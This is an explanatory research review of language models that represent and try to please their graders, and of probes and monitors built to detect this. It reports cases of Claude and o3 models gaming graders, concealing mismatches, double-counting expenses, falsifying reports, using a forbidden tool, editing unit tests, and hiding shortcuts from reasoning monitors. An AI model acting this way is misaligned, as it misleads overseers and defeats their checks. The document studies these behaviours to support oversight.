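Anthropic steered the model away from grader awareness on a random sample of tasks from the high-risk environments. It built three steering vectors by comparing a plain prompt about writing code with each of three others, in which the assistant will be graded in training, is exploiting its judge, or is using a style that exploits its judge. As a control, it used the difference between a sentence about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. It steered at every layer, at a strength low enough that it barely reduced output quality.

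In its messages to the user, the model often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The researchers counted these habits and found that steering against grader awareness made them less common. Steering also lowered the reward for behaviour, most of all with the vector built from the most specific prompt. The researchers did not measure other effects, but they report that steering mainly changed how the solutions were presented and not their overall content or approach.

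This supports the second claim, that the model uses the signal, because a representation linked to graders helps produce behaviour that graders reward. The representation is linked to approval and not just correctness, since the habits concern how the work looks. Anthropic calls these habits "not even obviously desirable".

The vectors may represent more than the presence of a grader, because a prompt about a graded training episode may also suggest formality, close instructions, or the absence of a real user. Steering away from any of these could make the model write fewer careful notes about its own conduct. The sentences about a train are a weak control because they have nothing to do with writing style. A better control would compare the plain prompt with a prompt about writing code for a formal report that nobody will grade.

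Another steering experiment, reported in *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, suggests that this is a real problem. It used a vector that runs between automated grading and its opposite. When the researchers steered a model strongly away from automated grading, it sometimes stopped committing to answers and wrote warm, conversational prose about the problem. The opposite of automated grading may therefore be chatting with a person, which affects tone whether or not the model expects a grade. On 100 coding tasks graded by hidden tests, performance was about the same in both steering directions.

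Anthropic gives two reasons why grader awareness could matter. It could prevent behaviour learned in training from carrying over to real use, or it could teach the model a general tendency to exploit whatever defines success. The steering results address only the first and leave the second open. The company says that testing the second would require steering *towards* grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour. The other experiment found, according to its title, that steering towards automated grading worsens alignment, which is a reason to run this test on Mythos 5.

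### Real use and more realistic prompts

If the habits depend on grader awareness, they should be weaker where the model expects no grader. Anthropic first confirmed that awareness was low in transcripts of its internal coding work. But real work differs from training tasks in many ways, so Anthropic also edited some training prompts to look more like real use. It rewrote the user's message and swapped in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment.

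After these edits, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, as they had under steering. Grader awareness, as the NLA measured it, fell only modestly, which should have had little effect on the habits if awareness were their only cause. This suggests that other features of the prompts influence the habits too. For example, the deployment software might lead the model to write shorter reports. The NLA may also have missed part of the drop in awareness.

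Anthropic concludes that the results are no cause for concern about the model's alignment. It made no changes to training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness. But it thinks too much grader awareness could affect how behaviour carries over from training to deployment, and it recommends monitoring that awareness.

Digital Applied sensibly advises software teams not to treat an agent's caveats as pure diligence, since some may be aimed at a grader. We can't tell from low grader awareness in real use whether the caveats there are sincere, because a habit that began as a way to please a grader could continue as a matter of style after the model has stopped representing the grader.

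### Later Claude models

Two later system cards report similar signs but don't repeat the measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes an NLA search of transcripts that monitoring systems had flagged as concerning. The search mostly used an early snapshot of the model. The first theme it lists is that the model represents a task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy. Because the transcripts were selected for bad behaviour, they can't show how common this is.

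In one of them, the model was checking expenses and noticed that a receipt broke two overlapping rules, so charging for both would count it twice. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The model's final report gave the double-counted total and left out the note.

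Anthropic also found such descriptions outside training. During internal use, Opus 5 opened a web page with a command-line tool, although its instructions forbade this. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it was considering how a grader might see the action. A model can apparently continue to have expectations about graders in settings that have none.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, measures *spoken* grader awareness. Claude Opus 4.8 read whole training transcripts and judged whether the model had reasoned about a grader or reward, ignoring cases where the prompt had already described the grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, most of the longer agentic coding episodes (in which the model works through many steps with tools) contained such reasoning, and the rate then stayed fairly constant. Opus 5 had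 a similar rate on matched coding tasks.

In the version of Mythos 5, by contrast, almost all of the awareness was unspoken, and it rose during training. But the cards don't show that Claude models have started to talk more about graders, because the models, tasks and monitors differed. The monitor for Mythos 5 looked only for references to instructions that did not exist, while the later one counted any reasoning about a grader.

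In environments meant to train alignment, Anthropic found spoken awareness in about 5% of Mythos 5.1's episodes at the end of training. The company considers awareness more worrying here because a model that recognises an alignment grader may undermine the grader's oversight.

Awareness of being graded can also accompany good behaviour. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, Mythos 5.1 supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It refused to make major life decisions for the user and kept suggesting friends, family and a therapist. The NLA described the conversation as, among other things, a "reward-model scoring example". Nobody knows whether the model would have behaved differently without that representation.

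### From a grader to a forecast of its verdict

None of these measurements shows that Mythos 5 predicts its score. Nominal awareness isn't a forecast. Exploitative awareness is closer to one, because the model must represent something about what the grader likes. But that could be a fixed rule, such as "graders like it when I flag my decisions". The same rule would apply to good and bad answers, so it wouldn't help the model tell them apart.

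The fall in reward under steering also doesn't establish whether the model predicts how it will be judged. If a sense of being graded leads the model to write careful notes, and the grader rewards careful notes, suppressing that sense will lower the reward even if the model never estimates its chances of a good grade.

NLAs are also a poor tool for finding a numerical forecast. Training rewards the verbalizer most for describing whatever accounts for most of the variation between hidden states. An estimate like V(s) might occupy one direction among thousands, so leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction. NLA descriptions mention graders but not probabilities of success, which is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't estimate those probabilities.

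A better test would compare several attempts at the same task. Training already produces a reward for every episode, and the probes can be run on any hidden state. Among attempts whose code is equally correct, researchers could check whether probe readings from early in an attempt predict which one the judge will score higher. They would also need to show that the probes predict this better than a careful reader of the text. Anthropic compares environments and episodes, but it does not report how the probe readings or the NLA results relate to the scores of individual attempts.

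The closest thing to a forecast in the NLA evidence comes from the expense report, where "the grader likely won't care" predicts a reaction to one particular choice. Opus 5 has also made such a prediction openly. In one multiple-choice question, its calculation gave 3,300, which was not among the options. According to Anthropic, it tried to guess which option the answer key listed as correct, chose 3,600, and left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch.

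In 16 of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, Opus 5 or an earlier snapshot of it found a way to earn more points from the grader. Each time it decided against it, reasoning that this would be gaming the test, a hack, or meaningless given the task's purpose.

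## Changing what OpenAI's o3 believes its grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models follow their grader or their developer when the two conflict. They changed what models believed about their grader and measured how much the models' behaviour changed, without looking inside the network. Signs of a grader in a model's hidden states, such as those Anthropic found in Mythos 5, don't show which of the two the model follows.

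### Why good behaviour is ambiguous

As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader earns the same reward as one that follows the developer, so training gives neither an advantage.

Many shortcuts of this kind disappear when the training data become more varied. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Training it on X-rays from many more hospitals would probably remove that shortcut. But every new task for a language model also comes with a grader, so a model that correctly anticipates the grader will do well on the new task too. This model and one that does what the developer intends behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, and training then favours the model that follows the grader.

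### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A simple experiment would teach a model that its grader likes a certain coding style and check whether the model adopts it. Højmark and colleagues first tried a version of this test on models they had trained to please a known party, but the test failed to identify that party. One of these models had learned to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents in which EU law favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), the model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and wrote comprehensions.

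The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and that another party, such as users, prefers style B. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of programs in which the first and second copies use style A, the measure is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)), the log-odds. The researchers use log-odds because a share that is already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

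A simple model shows what Δ captures. Let b be the original log-odds of style A, and let s be any effect that the documents have on both copies. Suppose that believing the grader prefers a style shifts the log-odds towards it by g, and that the same belief about the other party shifts them by d. Then

logit R₁ = b + s + g − d

logit R₂ = b + s − g + d

Δ = 2(g − d)

The shared effect s cancels. A positive Δ means the grader has more influence than the other party. If Δ is zero, the grader may still influence the model, but only as much as the other party does.

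The four parties were OpenAI's automatic code grader, people who use AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, a control expected to have little effect. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. For each party and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, totalling about 10 million tokens. The researchers then trained each copy to predict this text, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The documents described only what each party preferred. If they had also described AI models acting on those preferences, the copies could have imitated that behaviour even if they had no tendency of their own to please the parties.

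### Why the researchers didn't use the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but a model would probably not believe the claims there, because they are false and often implausible (one is that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops). A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model's answer looked loyal to users, but its stated reason for siding with them was that graders would reward that choice.

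A model trained to hold a belief may not use it. In early experiments, the models could state the new belief when asked but often failed to apply it to a task. The researchers changed the training to make the belief more prominent, but recall remained low in some tasks.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a related failure. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the grading, as a helpful way to expose those flaws. The hope was that a model that believed this could learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. A small Δ may therefore mean only that the model didn't adopt the belief. A large Δ is easier to interpret, since the documents must have influenced behaviour somehow.

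### Models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They told the model to act for one party in tasks where the three disagreed, and kept the runs in which its final action matched that party's preference. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and trained on the result.

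On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three versions. For example, the researchers taught copies of the grader-pleasing version opposite beliefs about whether the grader or users preferred comprehensions. The share of programs with comprehensions was 81 percentage points higher for copies taught that the grader preferred them than for copies taught that users did.

Three other sets of coding tasks gave mostly similar results, but on all three the user-pleasing version sided slightly more with the grader than with users. The researchers' explanation is that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users but not far enough. This is plausible, but it also means that a single reading can be unreliable evidence of a model's aim. Comparing two versions of one model is safer, because if the documents about the grader happen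 to be more convincing than the others, that should affect both versions.

The results also come from single training runs. In an earlier check, the researchers trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b five times in one setting, and the final share of comprehensions ranged from 82% to 86%. That spread is small compared with the typical gaps of 30 to 60 points, although any two runs shared more than four-fifths of their documents.

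### Four checkpoints of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairs that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairs changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on the short Python tasks and a task about keeping a promise. It was smaller on two other sets of tasks, and uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs.

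Højmark and colleagues take the small changes in the other pairs as evidence that the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. But a general increase in responsiveness could produce the same pattern if the model gives users, leadership and EU law about equal weight, because the gaps between those three would stay near zero while a small early preference for the grader would grow. They examined this possibility separately, along with longer reasoning and several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

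Tests that put information about graders in the prompt did not show a similar rise. In one set of these tests, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. These tests may have missed a real change, for the reasons the researchers give for avoiding prompts. The change may also be specific to the kinds of belief and task in the main experiment.

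### Breaking a promise

Coding style doesn't matter much in itself, so the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on honesty. A model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool and finish its task. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with about 300 runs per cell.

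| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases, usually breaking its promise when the leadership wanted honesty and usually keeping it when the leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty in the second case therefore doesn't show a commitment to honesty. The same copies also took a test in which they could falsify regulatory reports, and the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

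In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below where it had started, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promises more salient in general. In the simple model, this is the shared effect s, which lowers both rates and cancels out of the gap between them.

The late checkpoint seems to have been affected in the same way. With the documents in which the grader rewards finishing, it broke the promise in 87% of runs, which was close to its starting rate, so these documents did not make it more dishonest. The documents in which the grader rewards honesty greatly lowered the rate. The midpoint of the two late rates, in log-odds, is about 45%, far below the starting rate. We would expect this if both sets of documents encouraged honesty and, in one set, the belief that the grader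 rewards finishing roughly cancelled that effect.

The honesty test has only one pair of parties, so a larger gap could mean that the grader gained influence or that the leadership lost some. The model may also treat the grader's preference as the best evidence of what the task requires. Such a model would be trying to do the task, but would still let the grader define it.

These results also come from altered copies, and Højmark and colleagues assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs. They did not compare the original and altered models on a wide range of unrelated prompts.

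### Training that rewards cheating

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to cheat for reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where any program that passed the unit tests earned the reward. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to the trained models and the originals.

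On short Python tasks, the average shift towards whichever the grader preferred, comprehensions or loops, rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Kimi's change may have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less.

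The documents never mentioned editing tests, which has nothing to do with comprehensions. So training on one exploit had also made the models more responsive to a grader's preferences on an unrelated matter.

### Can reward shape a model that never thinks about it?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that trained agents generally do not pursue reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish, looking for it and carrying it to the bin. The agent can become very good at binning rubbish without representing the reward.

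Højmark and colleagues build this point into their definition. They do not count a model as reward-seeking just because it earns high reward or exploits a badly designed score. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race. The agent had learned a habit that scored well, but it had no concept of a grader.

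Their method can distinguish such habits from reward-seeking, at least in principle. If a model writes comprehensions purely out of habit, changing its beliefs about what its grader rewards should not affect how often it writes them, and Δ should be near zero. Δ was not near zero for the late o3 checkpoint, so habit alone doesn't explain its behavior on these tasks. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce a model whose choices depend on what it believes its grader rewards, though it doesn't contradict Turner's claim about agents in general. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so the same model might respond to beliefs about its grader when coding and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

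Turner's argument also raises the question of how reward-seeking could begin. Reward can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the share T of answers with some trait is

ΔT = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

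Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. These earn an average reward of 0.7 and the others earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.54. The covariance between reward and reasoning about the grader is 0.032. If answers multiply in proportion to their reward, the share involving this reasoning rises by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26%. If no answers involved it, the covariance would be zero and the reasoning could not spread.

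The equation doesn't require the trait to cause the higher reward. Reasoning about graders could spread just because it tends to occur in answers that are better for other reasons. A rise in reward-seeking during training therefore doesn't prove that reward-seeking caused the higher reward.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

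To see why, suppose a model is trained on 10,000 graded answers, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, a habit that helps with only one of them gets practice from 1,000 answers. With a thousand kinds, that falls to ten. In both cases, all 10,000 answers give the model practice at working out what the grader rewards and supplying it.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even when reward-seeking is very rare at the start, it dominates by the end if the training is varied enough. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the variety needed against the starting probability of reward-seeking is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time.

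This argument also applies to careful reading, arithmetic and an honest effort to do what the user asked. These help with many tasks too, so varied training should strengthen them as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has a particular advantage only where graders reward something other than good work. The o3 results can't test the prediction, because they come from one training run and nobody varied its range of tasks.

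The rise may also not be a general result of reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written during a course on AI safety, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with exact checkers, but found no such effect. Olmo's training may be of a kind that doesn't encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor choice of training settings.

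The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates may not apply to the model that OpenAI released. But safety training doesn't necessarily prevent models from learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that it could cheat on. It still learned to cheat, even when they kept rewarding it for following the constitution. The earlier training had some lasting effect, because the model cheated less than the original on tasks unlike the coding tasks. The study didn't measure beliefs about graders, so it remains unclear whether such training would reduce Δ.

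### Approval as an end or as a means

A model might seek its grader's approval as an end in itself (a terminal reward-seeker) or for the sake of something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it (an instrumental reward-seeker). Both kinds would follow the grader in these experiments, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both.

The difference would matter once the grader lost its power over the model. An instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep pleasing the grader and might pursue whatever goal it had been protecting. A terminal reward-seeker would still seek approval, and in an extreme case might try to take control of the process that produces the reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motivations that training can favour because they lead to behaviour that training reinforces.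 It argues that reward-seeking is not especially likely compared with the others.

The same kind of experiment could help separate terminal reward-seekers from instrumental ones. Researchers could give two copies of a model the same beliefs about what the grader prefers, but teach one that scores still affect its training and the other that they no longer do. A terminal reward-seeker should follow the grader's preferences in both cases, while an instrumental one should stop if it believes the scores don't affect its training.

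### Beliefs about a grader without a running score

In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues print, the late o3 checkpoint predicts a verdict. It considers telling the supervisor that it can't finish the task honestly, but reasons that the grader will run unit tests, which will fail, and that the grader will then fail it, so it makes the promise and breaks it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model makes such predictions.

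Even this prediction is a written comparison of two plans. The experiments did not test for a running estimate of reward in the hidden states, and a fixed rule such as "graders reward finished tasks" could produce the whole gap between 87% and 9%.

The altered copies would, however, be well suited to looking for such an estimate. A Python program works equally well with single or double quotes, so researchers could give both versions of a program to a copy that believes its grader prefers double quotes and to a copy that believes its grader prefers single quotes. If a value probe gave a higher reading in each copy for the style its grader supposedly prefers, that would be evidence of an internal estimate of approval and not just of correctness.

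## Whether these signals can be used to monitor a model

Most monitoring of language models relies on text. People or other models check an answer, and sometimes the reasoning before it, for errors or misconduct. They can miss a wrong answer that reads like a right one, and they can't see a reason the model never writes down. Hidden states might help with both problems. A probe could give a low chance of success to an answer that sounds confident, and a monitor could find a representation of the grader even when the transcript never mentions one.

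In one case from Claude Mythos 5's system card, a user asked the model to search a knowledge base exhaustively. The model made one tool call, declared that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Anthropic reports that a probe for violated instructions flagged the transcript. The NLA's descriptions of the final message included "token budget exhaustion", although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. A careful reader could have noticed that one search isn't exhaustive, but nothing in the transcript suggested that the model may have stopped because it treated its token budget as used up. Knowing this possible reason would help anyone trying to fix the problem.

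Probes also need little compute. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.953 for a probe that detects faulty reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree reached 0.823 and required generating five times as much text. The probe exceeded 0.9 in five of nine models but reached only 0.669 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.762 in a 14-billion-parameter model, so developers would have to test it again on each new model. Differences in question difficulty may account for part of these scores.

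### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, created a mismatch between hidden states and text by giving four small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replacing an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished the corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The models' stated confidence did not help, because it clustered at two extreme values and the answers in both clusters were wrong about equally often.

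This is limited support for monitoring, because the same probe was close to chance at predicting which corrupted conversations would end in a wrong final answer. The hidden states reflected the bad number whether or not the model later recovered from it. A program that rechecked the arithmetic could also have found the bad number in the text.

Goel and colleagues also tried intervening when the probe flagged an error. Telling the model to recheck its work made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. They got better results by sampling several continuations and keeping the one whose hidden state looked least like an error. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four answers and made none wrong, though four is too few to show much.

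### Where a line of reasoning fails

A monitor would be more useful if it could also identify the kind of failure, because different failures call for different responses. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026) tests this on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using about 36,000 hard maths problems. The researchers divided each reasoning trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. For traces that ended in a wrong answer, they sampled rollouts from about every second step, mostly 8 or 16 per step.

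They call the text up to a given step a recoverable prefix if the model can still reach the right answer from it. To decide this, they take the highest value at the current step or any later one in the same trace:

V*_t = max V(s_t′) over all t′ ≥ t

A prefix is recoverable if V*_t is above 0.1. Looking ahead in this way prevents a temporary setback from counting as the point of failure, as in this invented trace:

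| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Highest value from here on | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The value drops at step 2, but the model recovers at step 3, so the trace fails for good only at step 4. The researchers call a wrong trace like this a PIT. The best response would be to restart from a point before the fatal step. If even the starting point is unrecoverable, the trace is a capability gap, and trying again is unlikely to help. If every prefix is recoverable, it is a near miss, and another attempt may well succeed. Capability gaps were the most common failure in both models.

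Some probes learned only from the final label (whether the answer was right), others from rollout rates (the share of rollouts from each prefix that ended correctly), and others from the location of the fatal step.

The probe trained on final labels had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand that only an advantage of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used information from the hidden states. The probe's advantage was smaller than that in both models.

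The next table shows how often this probe missed a wrong answer, meaning that at the final step it still gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of failure | Missed in the 4B model | Missed in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| One fatal step (PIT) | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated overall, and it could still have these high miss rates because wrong answers were a minority. Raising the cutoff would flag more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

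The probe missed more PITs than near misses, even after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the chance of success at the start. The remaining gap was 12.5 percentage points in the larger model and 3.7 in the smaller. Perhaps traces that have gone irreversibly wrong show little doubt, like correct traces, while near misses still show some. If so, the probe is weakest on confident mistakes, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

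A probe trained on rollout rates ranked the failures in the opposite order from the final-label probe. Given a random PIT and a random near miss from the 8B model, the final-label probe gave the PIT the higher score 76% of the time, and the rollout-rate probe did so 40% of the time. Both probes used the same hidden states, but they differed in design as well as in training labels, so the labels may not be the only cause. Because two reasonable probes disagree about which failures look worse, a developer can't assume that a probe's score is "the model's estimate".

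None of the individual probes located the fatal step better than a rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained on the step's location came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and the rule did better in all ten runs. This probe saw the complete trace, so monitoring a model while it writes would be harder. In the larger model, a probe trained on rollout rates scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

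The hidden states may still contain the location of the fatal step. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training settings. The labels were noisy because they came from few rollouts, and in about half of the traces, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. Searching with rollouts came within two steps of the fatal step in 80% of cases, but this figure is inflated because the same rollouts had defined the correct location.

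### When bad answers are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1% of answers are bad, and that a monitor catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

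Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. If 20% of answers were bad, 80% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Mistakes on hard maths problems can be that common, but serious misconduct in ordinary use is presumably much rarer than 1%.

The monitor in this example is also better than most real probes. Its AUROC is about 0.96 if the scores for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about 34% of bad answers while flagging 5% of good ones. About 6% of the answers it flagged would be bad.

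Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who reads the 575 flagged answers will find 80 of the 100 bad ones without reading the other 9,425. If each alarm instead stops the model in the middle of a task, six out of seven interruptions will be unnecessary. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 64 bad answers and about 25 good ones would trigger both monitors, so 72% of the answers flagged by both would be bad. But monitors that both respond to the length of an answer, for example, will tend to make the same mistakes.

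### Measures that disagree

A second monitor helps only if it detects the same thing as the first. Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 on transcripts from an automated audit, in which another copy of the model set up scenarios to test its behaviour. The researchers compared hidden states from 300 tokens in each transcript with probe directions related to testing and monitoring. They also counted how many of the NLA's descriptions of those states mentioned a test. Afterwards, they asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the transcript was an artificial evaluation.

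All three measures distinguished the audits from real use, and all three were higher for scenarios that another Claude model rated as more suspicious. Their correlations with one another were small, but two measures can both correlate with suspiciousness and only weakly with each other. If each had a correlation of 0.3 with suspiciousness and they had nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be only 0.09.

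The measures disagreed most about audits based on real coding sessions. The probes scored these audits about the same as genuine sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question indicated much more awareness in the audits. Anthropic suggests that the three may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some of them are noisy or flawed. With the follow-up question, the model may realize it is in a test only when asked. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether the realistic audits had fooled the model, depending on whether they used only the probes or only the NLA.

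Open models show a similar gap between what a probe detects and what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, this direction distinguished test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. GPT-5.4 then judged 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from an honesty test, and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

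The probe's scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 at any layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. But mentions were so rare that a high correlation was impossible. If each answer counts separately, the highest possible correlation is about 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where 6.1% of answers showed some sign of awareness, and about 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where only 0.17% did.

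If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is poor evidence that it doesn't represent the test, but its rare mentions of tests can't confirm that the probe is right either. Steering gives somewhat better evidence for the probe, because in three of the four steered models, moving the hidden states towards the evaluation side made the models mention tests more often.

Monitors for grader awareness are equally hard to confirm, even though the probes and the NLA broadly agreed in Mythos 5.

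### Tailoring answers to the grader

A model could also use a forecast of approval at each point in an answer to choose the continuation most likely to be approved. This leads towards correct answers if the grader is reliable, but towards persuasive ones, whether or not they are correct, if it is unreliable.

The unfinished proof from the first section has a 10% chance of ending correctly and a 60% chance of approval. If the model could instead admit that it is stuck, but the grader would approve of this only 20% of the time, a model that chooses the option with the higher expected approval will finish the proof and present it with confidence. It doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, since it only has to compare the two chances of approval.

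A monitor could fail on the same answer, because open-ended work usually has no answer key and the labels for training a probe come from people or other models. A probe that predicts approval accurately would give this proof 0.60, so a monitor that flags scores below 0.50 would miss the mistake. A more persuasive mistake would score even higher. Testing the probe on new examples wouldn't reveal the problem if the same graders labelled them, because the labels would contain the same errors.

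Developers can reduce this risk by training the probe on tasks with known answers and testing it on wrong answers that the grader approved. But correctness probes have transferred unevenly between subjects, so a probe trained on maths may not work on legal advice. Training the model may also cause its representation of how well things are going to follow approval. A persuasive wrong answer would then produce a high internal reading, leaving the monitor no mismatch to detect.

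There is some evidence that models behave better when they represent being tested. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 against a direction for behaving differently when observed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more in the audits. For example, it was more willing to accept an authorisation it couldn't verify. In the transcripts with the largest effects, it often noted a concern in its reasoning and then went ahead anyway. However, some unrelated control directions had effects of similar size on misbehaviour, so the act of steering may have caused part of the increase.

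This still falls short of a model that consults a running forecast of its grade. A model can tailor its answers to some extent with a fixed rule about what graders like, but a forecast would let it identify the particular mistakes a grader is likely to catch and correct only those.

### When training penalises written reasoning

Training can also damage the signals that people monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

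Anyone monitoring the reasoning for words related to shortcuts would have wrongly thought that the problem was shrinking. During training, those words became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The reasoning therefore became a worse guide to the model's behaviour mainly because the model took new shortcuts without mentioning them.

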